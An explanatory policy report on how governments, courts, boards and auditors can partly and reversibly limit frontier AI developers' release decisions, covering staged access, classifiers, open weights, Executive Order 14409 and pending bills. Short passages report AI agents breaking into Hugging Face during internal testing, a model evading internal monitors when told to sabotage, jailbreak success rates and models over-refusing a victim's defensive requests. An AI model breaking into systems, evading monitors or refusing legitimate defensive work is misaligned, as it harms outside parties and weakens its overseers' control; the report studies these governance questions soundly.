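# How outside institutions can limit a frontier AI developer's deployment decisions, in part and reversibly

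## Who decides on a release, and how outsiders can limit the decision

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train these models. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to chosen customers or to the developer's own staff. By default, the developer alone decides when to deploy a model, to whom and in what form. Legislatures, regulators, courts, auditors and company boards can each restrict part of that decision and later lift the restriction. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that who controls deployment is a practical question.

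### From training to the public

A model's release is more like a series of decisions than a single event. Each decision gives more people or more software access to the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that a model passes through. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Early on, when nobody is sure how the model behaves, the company relies mainly on containment. Later it relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

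External deployment usually happens in steps. A developer can start with a limited preview for a few trusted customers, move to general release, and keep changing the model after that. Opening access in steps, with a decision between them, is called staged release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published plan for severe risks, lists this gradual expansion of access as a possible safeguard, along with identity checks and usage limits that vary by customer.

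Updates can also count as new deployments. Under the same plan, OpenAI reviews a model again if a change in its conditions of use makes the earlier reports out of date, such as letting customers train the model further or publishing its weights (the trained parameters). A small update that brings an unexpectedly large jump in capability also needs review. If a model stayed below the danger thresholds, most lesser variants of it are released without new safety measures.

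AI models can harm outsiders during internal testing, a stage that is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during such testing. An outside institution whose power began at public launch would have been too late to prevent this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. The company also paused part of its training for two weeks.

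### Who signs off

OpenAI's plan describes the chain of approval in some detail. It is one company's example, and other developers may arrange approval differently.

Before a covered deployment, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper work, such as having experts try to provoke harmful behaviour. "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented route to such harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them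 even during development. A Safeguards Report describes these safeguards, and the panel then recommends what to do.

The panel's recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to release and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the panel, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the panel's members and chair. The company seeks outside testing and outside expert opinion when it thinks they are warranted. Only the board of directors may reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course.

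It is uncertain how much of this will survive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was reworking the plan in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the plan, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). By November OpenAI was writing that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the advisory panel, which leaves open whether they must be. The company also has a second plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI's own practices sometimes go further than those laws require, and it remains free to change the practices that do.

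In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written the threshold and judged whether Astra met it, and its plan did not call for anyone outside the company to agree. The company deserves some credit for reporting an unwelcome result, but different managers could have interpreted the same tests differently.

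### Why limit the choice, and why only in part

The case for an outside limit starts with the fact that the developer collects the revenue from an early release, while much of the harm from a bad one falls on people who aren't its customers. Competition makes this worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks good examples can partly counteract it. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

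Under OpenAI's plan, the company may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. These are real conditions, but competitive pressure has still led a well-meaning company to leave itself an exception, because it cannot bind its competitors the way a public rule can.

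The main reason not to give a regulator the whole decision is that it knows less than the developer. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by Ferren and Nguyen, examines a June 2026 order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models up to thirty days before trusted partners receive them. Nguyen argues that only the laboratories can see frontier capabilities, so the government depends on them for access. He adds that narrow criteria for triggering tests let dangerous models through untested, while broad criteria overwhelm the few people able to test them.

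Capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI has proposed basing capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. Anthropic (2026) describes the evaluation and governance of frontier AI as a young discipline in introducing its own proposals for regulation.

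A regulator with poor information may allow a harmful release, and some releases cannot be undone, or it may block a release that would have helped people. The victims of a mistaken block are less visible. For example, blocking a model that finds software flaws keeps it from attackers but also from the people who repair those flaws. Competitors abroad also continue their work while a release is held back. Ferren recounts that the White House pulled a draft with a ninety-day window over fears for competitiveness with China, then signed the thirty-day version.

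Some invented numbers show what a temporary limit adds. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs society 100 units, releasing a safe one brings 20, and a permanent block brings 0. Immediate release is then worth, on average,

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Now let a regulator hold the model for a month, at a cost of 1, while testers examine it. If they catch a share *q* of dangerous models and never condemn a safe one, the hold is worth

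0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 × (1 − *q*) − 1 = 7 + 10*q*.

With perfect tests, the hold has a value of 17, far better than release or a ban. If the tests are useless, nobody learns anything during the wait and the value falls to 7, which is worse than releasing at once. The hold is better than immediate release only if testers catch more than one in ten dangerous models.

The calculation is different for the developer. If it keeps the whole benefit but bears a tenth of the harm, immediate release is worth 17 to it, the same as a hold with perfect tests. If it would lose any ground to a rival during the month, immediate release is better for it. Nobody has reliable estimates of these quantities, especially the 10 per cent, which is a reason to prefer limits that can change as the estimates do.

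A partial limit confines the regulator's mistakes to the capability or customers it covers. If the limit is revocable, the regulator can correct those mistakes, but lobbying can persuade it to lift the limit as easily as evidence can.

### Between full discretion and a ban

At the federal level in the United States, companies had almost full discretion over releases in late 2026, limited somewhat by their own promises. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Amodei signed and welcomed the accord. He also argues, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026),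 that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities. If nobody can control such a system, a month of testing will not make it safe, and a temporary limit only postpones the harm. Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. His argument depends mostly on the last claim, which is the one his critics reject. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites safety experts who think his proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

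Public takeover would replace the company's judgement with the state's, but the state is hardly a neutral judge of what should be deployed, because it wants the technology for itself. Ferren recalls that in February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's model afterwards.

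Several proposals fall in between. Amodei wants the government to be able to halt a model's development temporarily. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors; InfoCom notes that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. OpenAI's leaders favour capability limits that society could adjust as confidence in safety techniques grows, but leave open who would enforce them. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have a stake in these rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That suspicion is a good reason to examine a limit's exact terms as well as who supports it.

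### Six features of a limit

Six features describe any such limit. The table applies them to an invented case. A developer is about to release a model that may be able to break into computer systems, and an agency imposes a 30-day hold on that capability for one group of customers.

| Feature | What it settles | The invented hold |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may use the power | A public testing agency |
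| Trigger | What must happen before the holder may act | The developer's own tests show that the model can exploit software flaws unaided |
| Scope | Which models, capabilities, users or places the limit covers | This capability only, for customers who have not proved their identity |
| Default rule | What happens if the deadline passes without a decision | Access opens |
| Duration | How long the limit lasts | 30 days, renewable once |
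| End | What lifts the limit, and who can lift it | Expiry, early approval by the agency, or a court order |

Almost all of the release goes ahead on launch day. Security firms with verified identities get the full model, and unverified customers get it with one function switched off. The agency spends the month checking whether the developer's safeguards work.

The hold would be a very different power if access stayed closed when the agency missed its deadline, because an understaffed agency could then block the capability indefinitely without deciding anything. Under the current default, access opens when the deadline passes, so the developer gains from every delay at the agency. The trigger also depends on the developer's own tests, which gives a company that wants to avoid the hold a reason not to test very hard. An agency that ran its own tests would need access to the model before launch.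 The trigger's wording can also become outdated. A commentary in Lawfare warns that many bills treat AI as a static technology and that their definitions may miss future models.

The features also help to distinguish proposals that sound alike. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, which sounds like the Sanders–Casar ban, but its director told AP that the halt would give Congress time to write good laws. The halt is therefore very broad but meant to be temporary, whereas the bill sets no end to its ban.

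### Five kinds of power

The powers themselves differ in how much of the decision they take away.

A veto lets its holder block a deployment until the holder withdraws the veto or someone overrules it. A condition allows the deployment if the developer does something first, such as checking customers' identities. A delay postpones the deployment but leaves open whether it should go ahead. A duty to explain leaves the choice with the developer but requires it to give its reasons to the public or an authority, so that others can object or sue. A power to replace the decision-maker goes furthest, because the holder can decide in the developer's place or install someone who will. Unlike a veto, this power can be used to order a release or to choose a course that the developer never proposed.

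The invented hold is a delay. With the opposite default rule it would work as a veto whenever the agency stayed silent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed outside evaluation in mid-2026, but their proposals give outsiders different powers over deployment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a deployment, while Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs that power with a warning against "overly broad or heavy-handed" regulation. Powers differ in a similar way inside OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations and the board can reverse a decision and substitute another.

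Most of these powers depend on access to information, which is not itself on the list. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will get "deep access" to its internal models and systems, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators can publish what they find, which may embarrass the company or alert a regulator, but access alone does not let them stop a release.

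The holders of these powers include legislatures, government testing bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, export-control authorities and the European Commission. Courts and attorneys general can act through litigation, as California's attorney general did by suing OpenAI in November 2026. Private auditors, company boards and the trusts or foundations that oversee some developers are closer to the decision, and their powers come partly from law and partly from the company's own documents.

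## What can be restricted in part, and what cannot be taken back

An outside institution can limit a release only where somebody still controls access to the model. Most frontier models are hosted, meaning they run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and customers send them requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, a customer or a whole country, and can reverse that decision the next day. It loses that control when it publishes the weights. The developer fully controls models that stay inside the company, but outsiders may not know they exist.

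### Restricting customers

A developer can release a model only to approved customers at first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that received the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic had no plan to offer this version to the public. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access.

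In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but limited its strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of "alpha testers". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders, after observing the testers' experience. In November, it also released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers first, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

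A developer can remove a customer as quickly as it can disable an account, but admitting one takes longer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing into a three-tier programme in October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks, and a review may take a few weeks. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier together with the US government, so a public body already has some influence over which customers are admitted. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies were helping to decide which defenders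 get the best tools.

When a developer limits a model to selected customers, access can still leak through the people who have it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how a handful of users in a private online chat reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly still had access about two weeks later but had not used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. A security executive quoted in the article was not surprised, since a list of 40 companies probably meant that thousands of people had access.

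The developer also needs to know that the person using an account is the customer it approved. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, legal attestations and, for individual accounts from September 2026, hardware security keys (physical devices needed to log in). These measures make a stolen password less useful, but they do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the model. The developer needs records to detect that kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

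### Restricting capabilities

A developer can also give everyone the same model and block some of what it can do. The usual tool is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards. When its classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Early data on the first public version, Fable 5, showed that at least 95 per cent of sessions never switched to a fallback model, SecurityWeek reports.

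Anthropic tested how finely classifiers can divide a capability. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, each requiring a multistage cyber operation, and five attempts at each. Under the public settings, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The model was the same throughout, so the settings account for nearly all of the difference.

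A developer can change a classifier's settings for one customer almost at once, but some refusals come from the model's own training and take longer to change. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5 per cent with the classifiers on and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue access, which switches them off. To lift the restriction, OpenAI needed a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and which completed 95.0 per cent. A regulator that wanted to tighten trained refusals would also have to wait for more training.

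Users can sometimes get around capability limits with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's jailbreak tests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and account monitoring, so this calculation only illustrates why a high refusal rate can mislead. More reassuringly, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many requests.

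Blocking too much also does harm. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the models refused. This hindered the victim, which turned instead to an open Chinese model with fewer limits. Anthropic has since loosened its filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. A law that required only "a classifier" would leave the developer to decide how much it blocks.

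Developers' judgements of what is safe enough can also change quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. On 9 June, it announced Fable 5. The safeguards may well have been almost ready on 2 June, but an outside body could not have known that without seeing the tests.

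### Volume, region and resellers

A cap on the number of requests limits how much harm one account can do before somebody notices, and the developer can raise or lower it immediately. Caps also slow distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Users can get around a cap by spreading requests over many accounts. A cap is also little help when a single answer is enough to do harm, such as a working method of breaking into a bank, and cutting off the account later does not recover answers the user already has.

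Regional limits usually rely on network addresses, billing details or the location of the data centre. Developers can change these limits quickly, but users abroad can get around them by connecting through a permitted country. A separate cloud environment is harder to get into. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announces access to Mythos 5.2 for verified public-sector teams in AWS GovCloud (US), Amazon's separate cloud for American government work. Location also doesn't reliably indicate nationality, and in June 2026 Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality.

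Cloud resellers complicate all of these restrictions. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic, so the same customer list had to be applied in four places. Anthropic's October programme treats the channels differently, and customers on Amazon's service can take part only if they are eligible for an additional monitoring system. A developer can close a whole channel quickly, but it may need the reseller's help to find and remove one customer. If the reseller knows its customers poorly, a banned user may return under another name. An order addressed only to the developer could therefore leave out a reseller whose cooperation is needed to carry it out.

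### Models that never leave the company

Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent several weeks using it to find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A rule triggered by release to the general public would not have covered that work or the later use by Glasswing partners.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the problem to product law, where duties begin when a company puts something on the market. This makes sense for most household products, which can hardly hurt the public before they go on sale, but an AI agent with an internet connection can do harm before its release, as happened to Hugging Face. Internal models also change continuously, without the distinct versions that customers expect, so a single check soon goes out of date. Regulators know even less about internal models than about public ones.

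Existing law may cover some internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) examines more than 20 legal texts for language that could apply under particular interpretations. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. A legislature could avoid the ambiguity by tying duties to a model's capability or to its first use by staff, but the regulator would still depend on the company to report when a model had reached either point.

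Internal use is technically easy to restrict. The developer can limit which employees and programs reach a model, isolate it from the internet, or shut it down within minutes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation and monitoring, as well as a test of Astra's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) that could block internal use. But the monitoring has gaps, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI also did not learn of the Hugging Face attack by its own agents until a week later.

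### Why published weights stay published

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy, alter and share them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible for this reason. A government could order the original download page to be taken down, which would slow new users but leave every existing copy working.

Safeguards are also less reliable once a model has been downloaded. Users can train the model to comply with harmful requests or delete the code that filters its answers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. They could just as easily remove a shutdown function of the kind the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require. The developer cannot watch for abuse or trace it to a user, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework adds, however, that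 the largest open models take expertise to run and modify, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

Developers can build some protection into a model's weights. Training a finished model to refuse often leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and a little further training can make it accessible again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore filter dangerous material out of the data before training begins. But the developer must choose what to filter in advance and cannot stop users from supplying the missing material later.

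An outside limit on open weights has to work before publication. A developer can host a model for six months and then publish the weights, but it cannot publish the weights and later restrict the model to hosted access. The case for making it wait is weaker when comparable weights are already public. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open model gpt-oss-120b performed almost as well as its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and so did other companies' open models. Withholding one more such model would have protected people less than withholding the first.

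### What the ability to withdraw is worth

Some invented numbers, separate from those in the earlier example, show how much depends on being able to take a model back. Suppose a model is worth +10 if it is safe and has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the developer publishes the weights and the model proves dangerous, society loses 100. The expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

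Now suppose the developer waits for a perfect test, at a cost of 1, and releases the model only if it is safe:

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

Finally, suppose it hosts the model immediately and withdraws it after a loss of 5 if it turns out to be dangerous:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

Hosting immediately is slightly better than waiting here, and both are far better than publishing the weights. But whether hosting is better than waiting depends on how much harm occurs before the withdrawal. If that loss is *L*, hosting is worth 9 − 0.1*L* and waiting is worth 8, so waiting is better when *L* exceeds 10.

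If harm accumulates at one unit a day, a developer that takes a week to notice loses 7 units, and hosting is still better than waiting, with a value of 8.3. If the developer takes two weeks, the value of hosting falls to 7.6, and waiting would have been better. An imperfect test raises the threshold for waiting. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, waiting for it is better only if the loss before withdrawal exceeds 20 units, assuming the developer hosts whatever passes.

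Economists call this idea quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed it in 1974 for irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Someone who expects to learn more should count the value of still being able to act on what they learn, even if they are indifferent to risk. Suppose the developer in the example cannot host the model and must either publish the weights or hold them back. Without a test, its best choice is never to release the model, which is worth 0. Holding the model back is worth 9 if there is a test, before subtracting the loss from waiting, and publishing the weights now gives up that 9.

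This supports waiting only if somebody will learn something in the meantime. It also has little bearing on harm that arrives all at once, since a single attack could pass the threshold before anyone could withdraw the model. And withdrawing a model does more harm as customers come to depend on it. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write repairs and check software before release, so taking it away would leave their own users less protected. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice if withdrawal would cause such customers an extra loss of more than 5. Customers with that much to lose will also press the developer and the government to leave the model running.

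A hold on a model's release is useful for less time when competitors can soon match the model. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without adequate safeguards. Once one of those companies published its model's weights, attackers would have the capability anyway, and keeping Mythos from more defenders would do more harm than good.

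## Government review before release

In a government review before release, a public body examines a model, or chooses who will examine it, while the release is on hold. By late 2026 the United States had a voluntary review and several bills that proposed a compulsory one. China had required a review since 2023, though mainly for a different kind of risk.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

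President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's specialist AI testers, has only a consulting role, and even that was added after the May draft, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

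To decide which models the order covers, the agencies first develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model performs advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

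Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, and it hides from attackers what the government is worried about. But a developer may not know where the threshold lies, so the order lets developers ask during a model's development whether it is covered.

If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then jointly choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

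The 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to those other partners, which may be weeks before the public can use it. The order puts no limit on how long the partner stage lasts. It doesn't require the government to reach a conclusion, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. The order doesn't stop a developer that learns of a serious problem on day 29 from releasing the model on day 31.

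BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed to cut the May draft's 90 days to 14. PBS describes the final 30 days as shorter than some in the industry expected, so companies did not all want or expect the same number of days.

The review section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using the section as the legal basis for a licence, but the order also preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers later in June, when it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned review to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reads the disclaimer as forbidding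 that approach, which is broader than the wording supports.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies were supposed to turn these few paragraphs into a working framework by 1 August. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) follows the drafting through press reports. On 1 July the White House was in "advanced talks" with developers about voluntary standards. By 27 July it had shared a draft with them and was collecting their comments, but it had not made the draft public by the end of the month.

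The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question directly affects safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute also examines models before their release.

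Little is known about how the government has used the framework. The strongest claim is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, where the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to legislate, so it has a reason to emphasise how disorderly the current arrangement is, and without a published framework outsiders cannot easily check how often releases are blocked. There is firmer evidence that officials help choose customers, as they do for the least restricted tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

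Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to plan. In August a group of Democratic senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set in law. They argued, partly on commercial grounds, that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use American models, and that the government could still act quickly against real risks (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

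### The release of GPT-5.6

The best-documented American case predates the framework. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June 2026 that the government wanted the company's next model, GPT-5.6, to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

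The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration thought a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

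OpenAI announced the limited preview of three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says around 20 organisations had access, all of them approved by the government. OpenAI said that it was starting with a small group at the government's request, that the partners' "participation has been shared with the government", and that general release would follow in the coming weeks. Its statement does not make clear whether officials approved each partner or were only told who the partners were.

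OpenAI agreed to the delay but disliked the precedent. DW quotes its view that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions. A White House official disputed that any restrictions had existed, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

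The executive order describes a period of government access before the partner stage, whereas the GPT-5.6 request restricted what happened after partners had the model. The restriction also had no published end date. In practice, for those 13 days, wider access stayed closed by default until the government was satisfied.

### Was this licensing?

A licensing authority can refuse permission and can punish a company that goes ahead without it. There is good evidence that the government could refuse permission. Altman told his staff that officials were approving customers, and outside reports agree that they did so case by case. At least for the preview, this is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that it grants no permission.

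The evidence on punishment is less direct. OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary, and no law required it to wait. But that month the government had used other powers against Anthropic, through a Commerce Department order that left the company no choice but to take its models offline, as Fortune (2026) recounts in contrasting the two companies. OpenAI could see the risk of refusing without an explicit threat. Nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused, so it is unclear how voluntary the arrangement was.

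The short delay fits either interpretation. OpenAI might have held a limited preview of GPT-5.6 anyway, since such previews are common in the industry and it later chose one for the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. But its objection to the process suggests that it would have preferred different terms.

In the phrase "licensing system", the word "system" is easier to dispute than "licensing". The think tank Third Way points out in *Check Before Launch* that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Fable 5, yet the government treated the two models very differently. It asks whether officials were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. A licensing system would apply the same test to both companies. In June 2026 the government seems to have had the power to hold a release but no settled rule for using it. The unpublished framework may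 have supplied one since. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described the administration's approach as effectively licensing.

### Bills for a compulsory review

In 2025, before the executive order, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory Energy Department testing of the most powerful models before they reached the market. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would cover developers whose systems exceeded a set amount of computing power. A computing threshold is easy to check before training ends, but it misses smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. The classified benchmark measures danger more directly, but it can be used only once there is a model to test.

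The bills of late 2026 differ mainly in who examines the model and what happens if nobody reaches a decision.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make something like the executive order's review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and the developer would give the NSA access to the model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range than the order covers.

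The NSA has 30 days to review a model and can extend the review by another 30. The developer can then generally deploy the model only if it carries out the agency's recommendations. But if the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace this review because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

A separate bill for an AI Safety Board would have set the review at 45 days. Opponents blocked it in the Senate in September.

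Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, but it would rely on private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against a standard. These organisations would produce most of the evidence, and the regulator would have to judge how far to trust it.

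The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three frontier bills they compare. Amodei's November proposals also include compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, Common Dreams reports.

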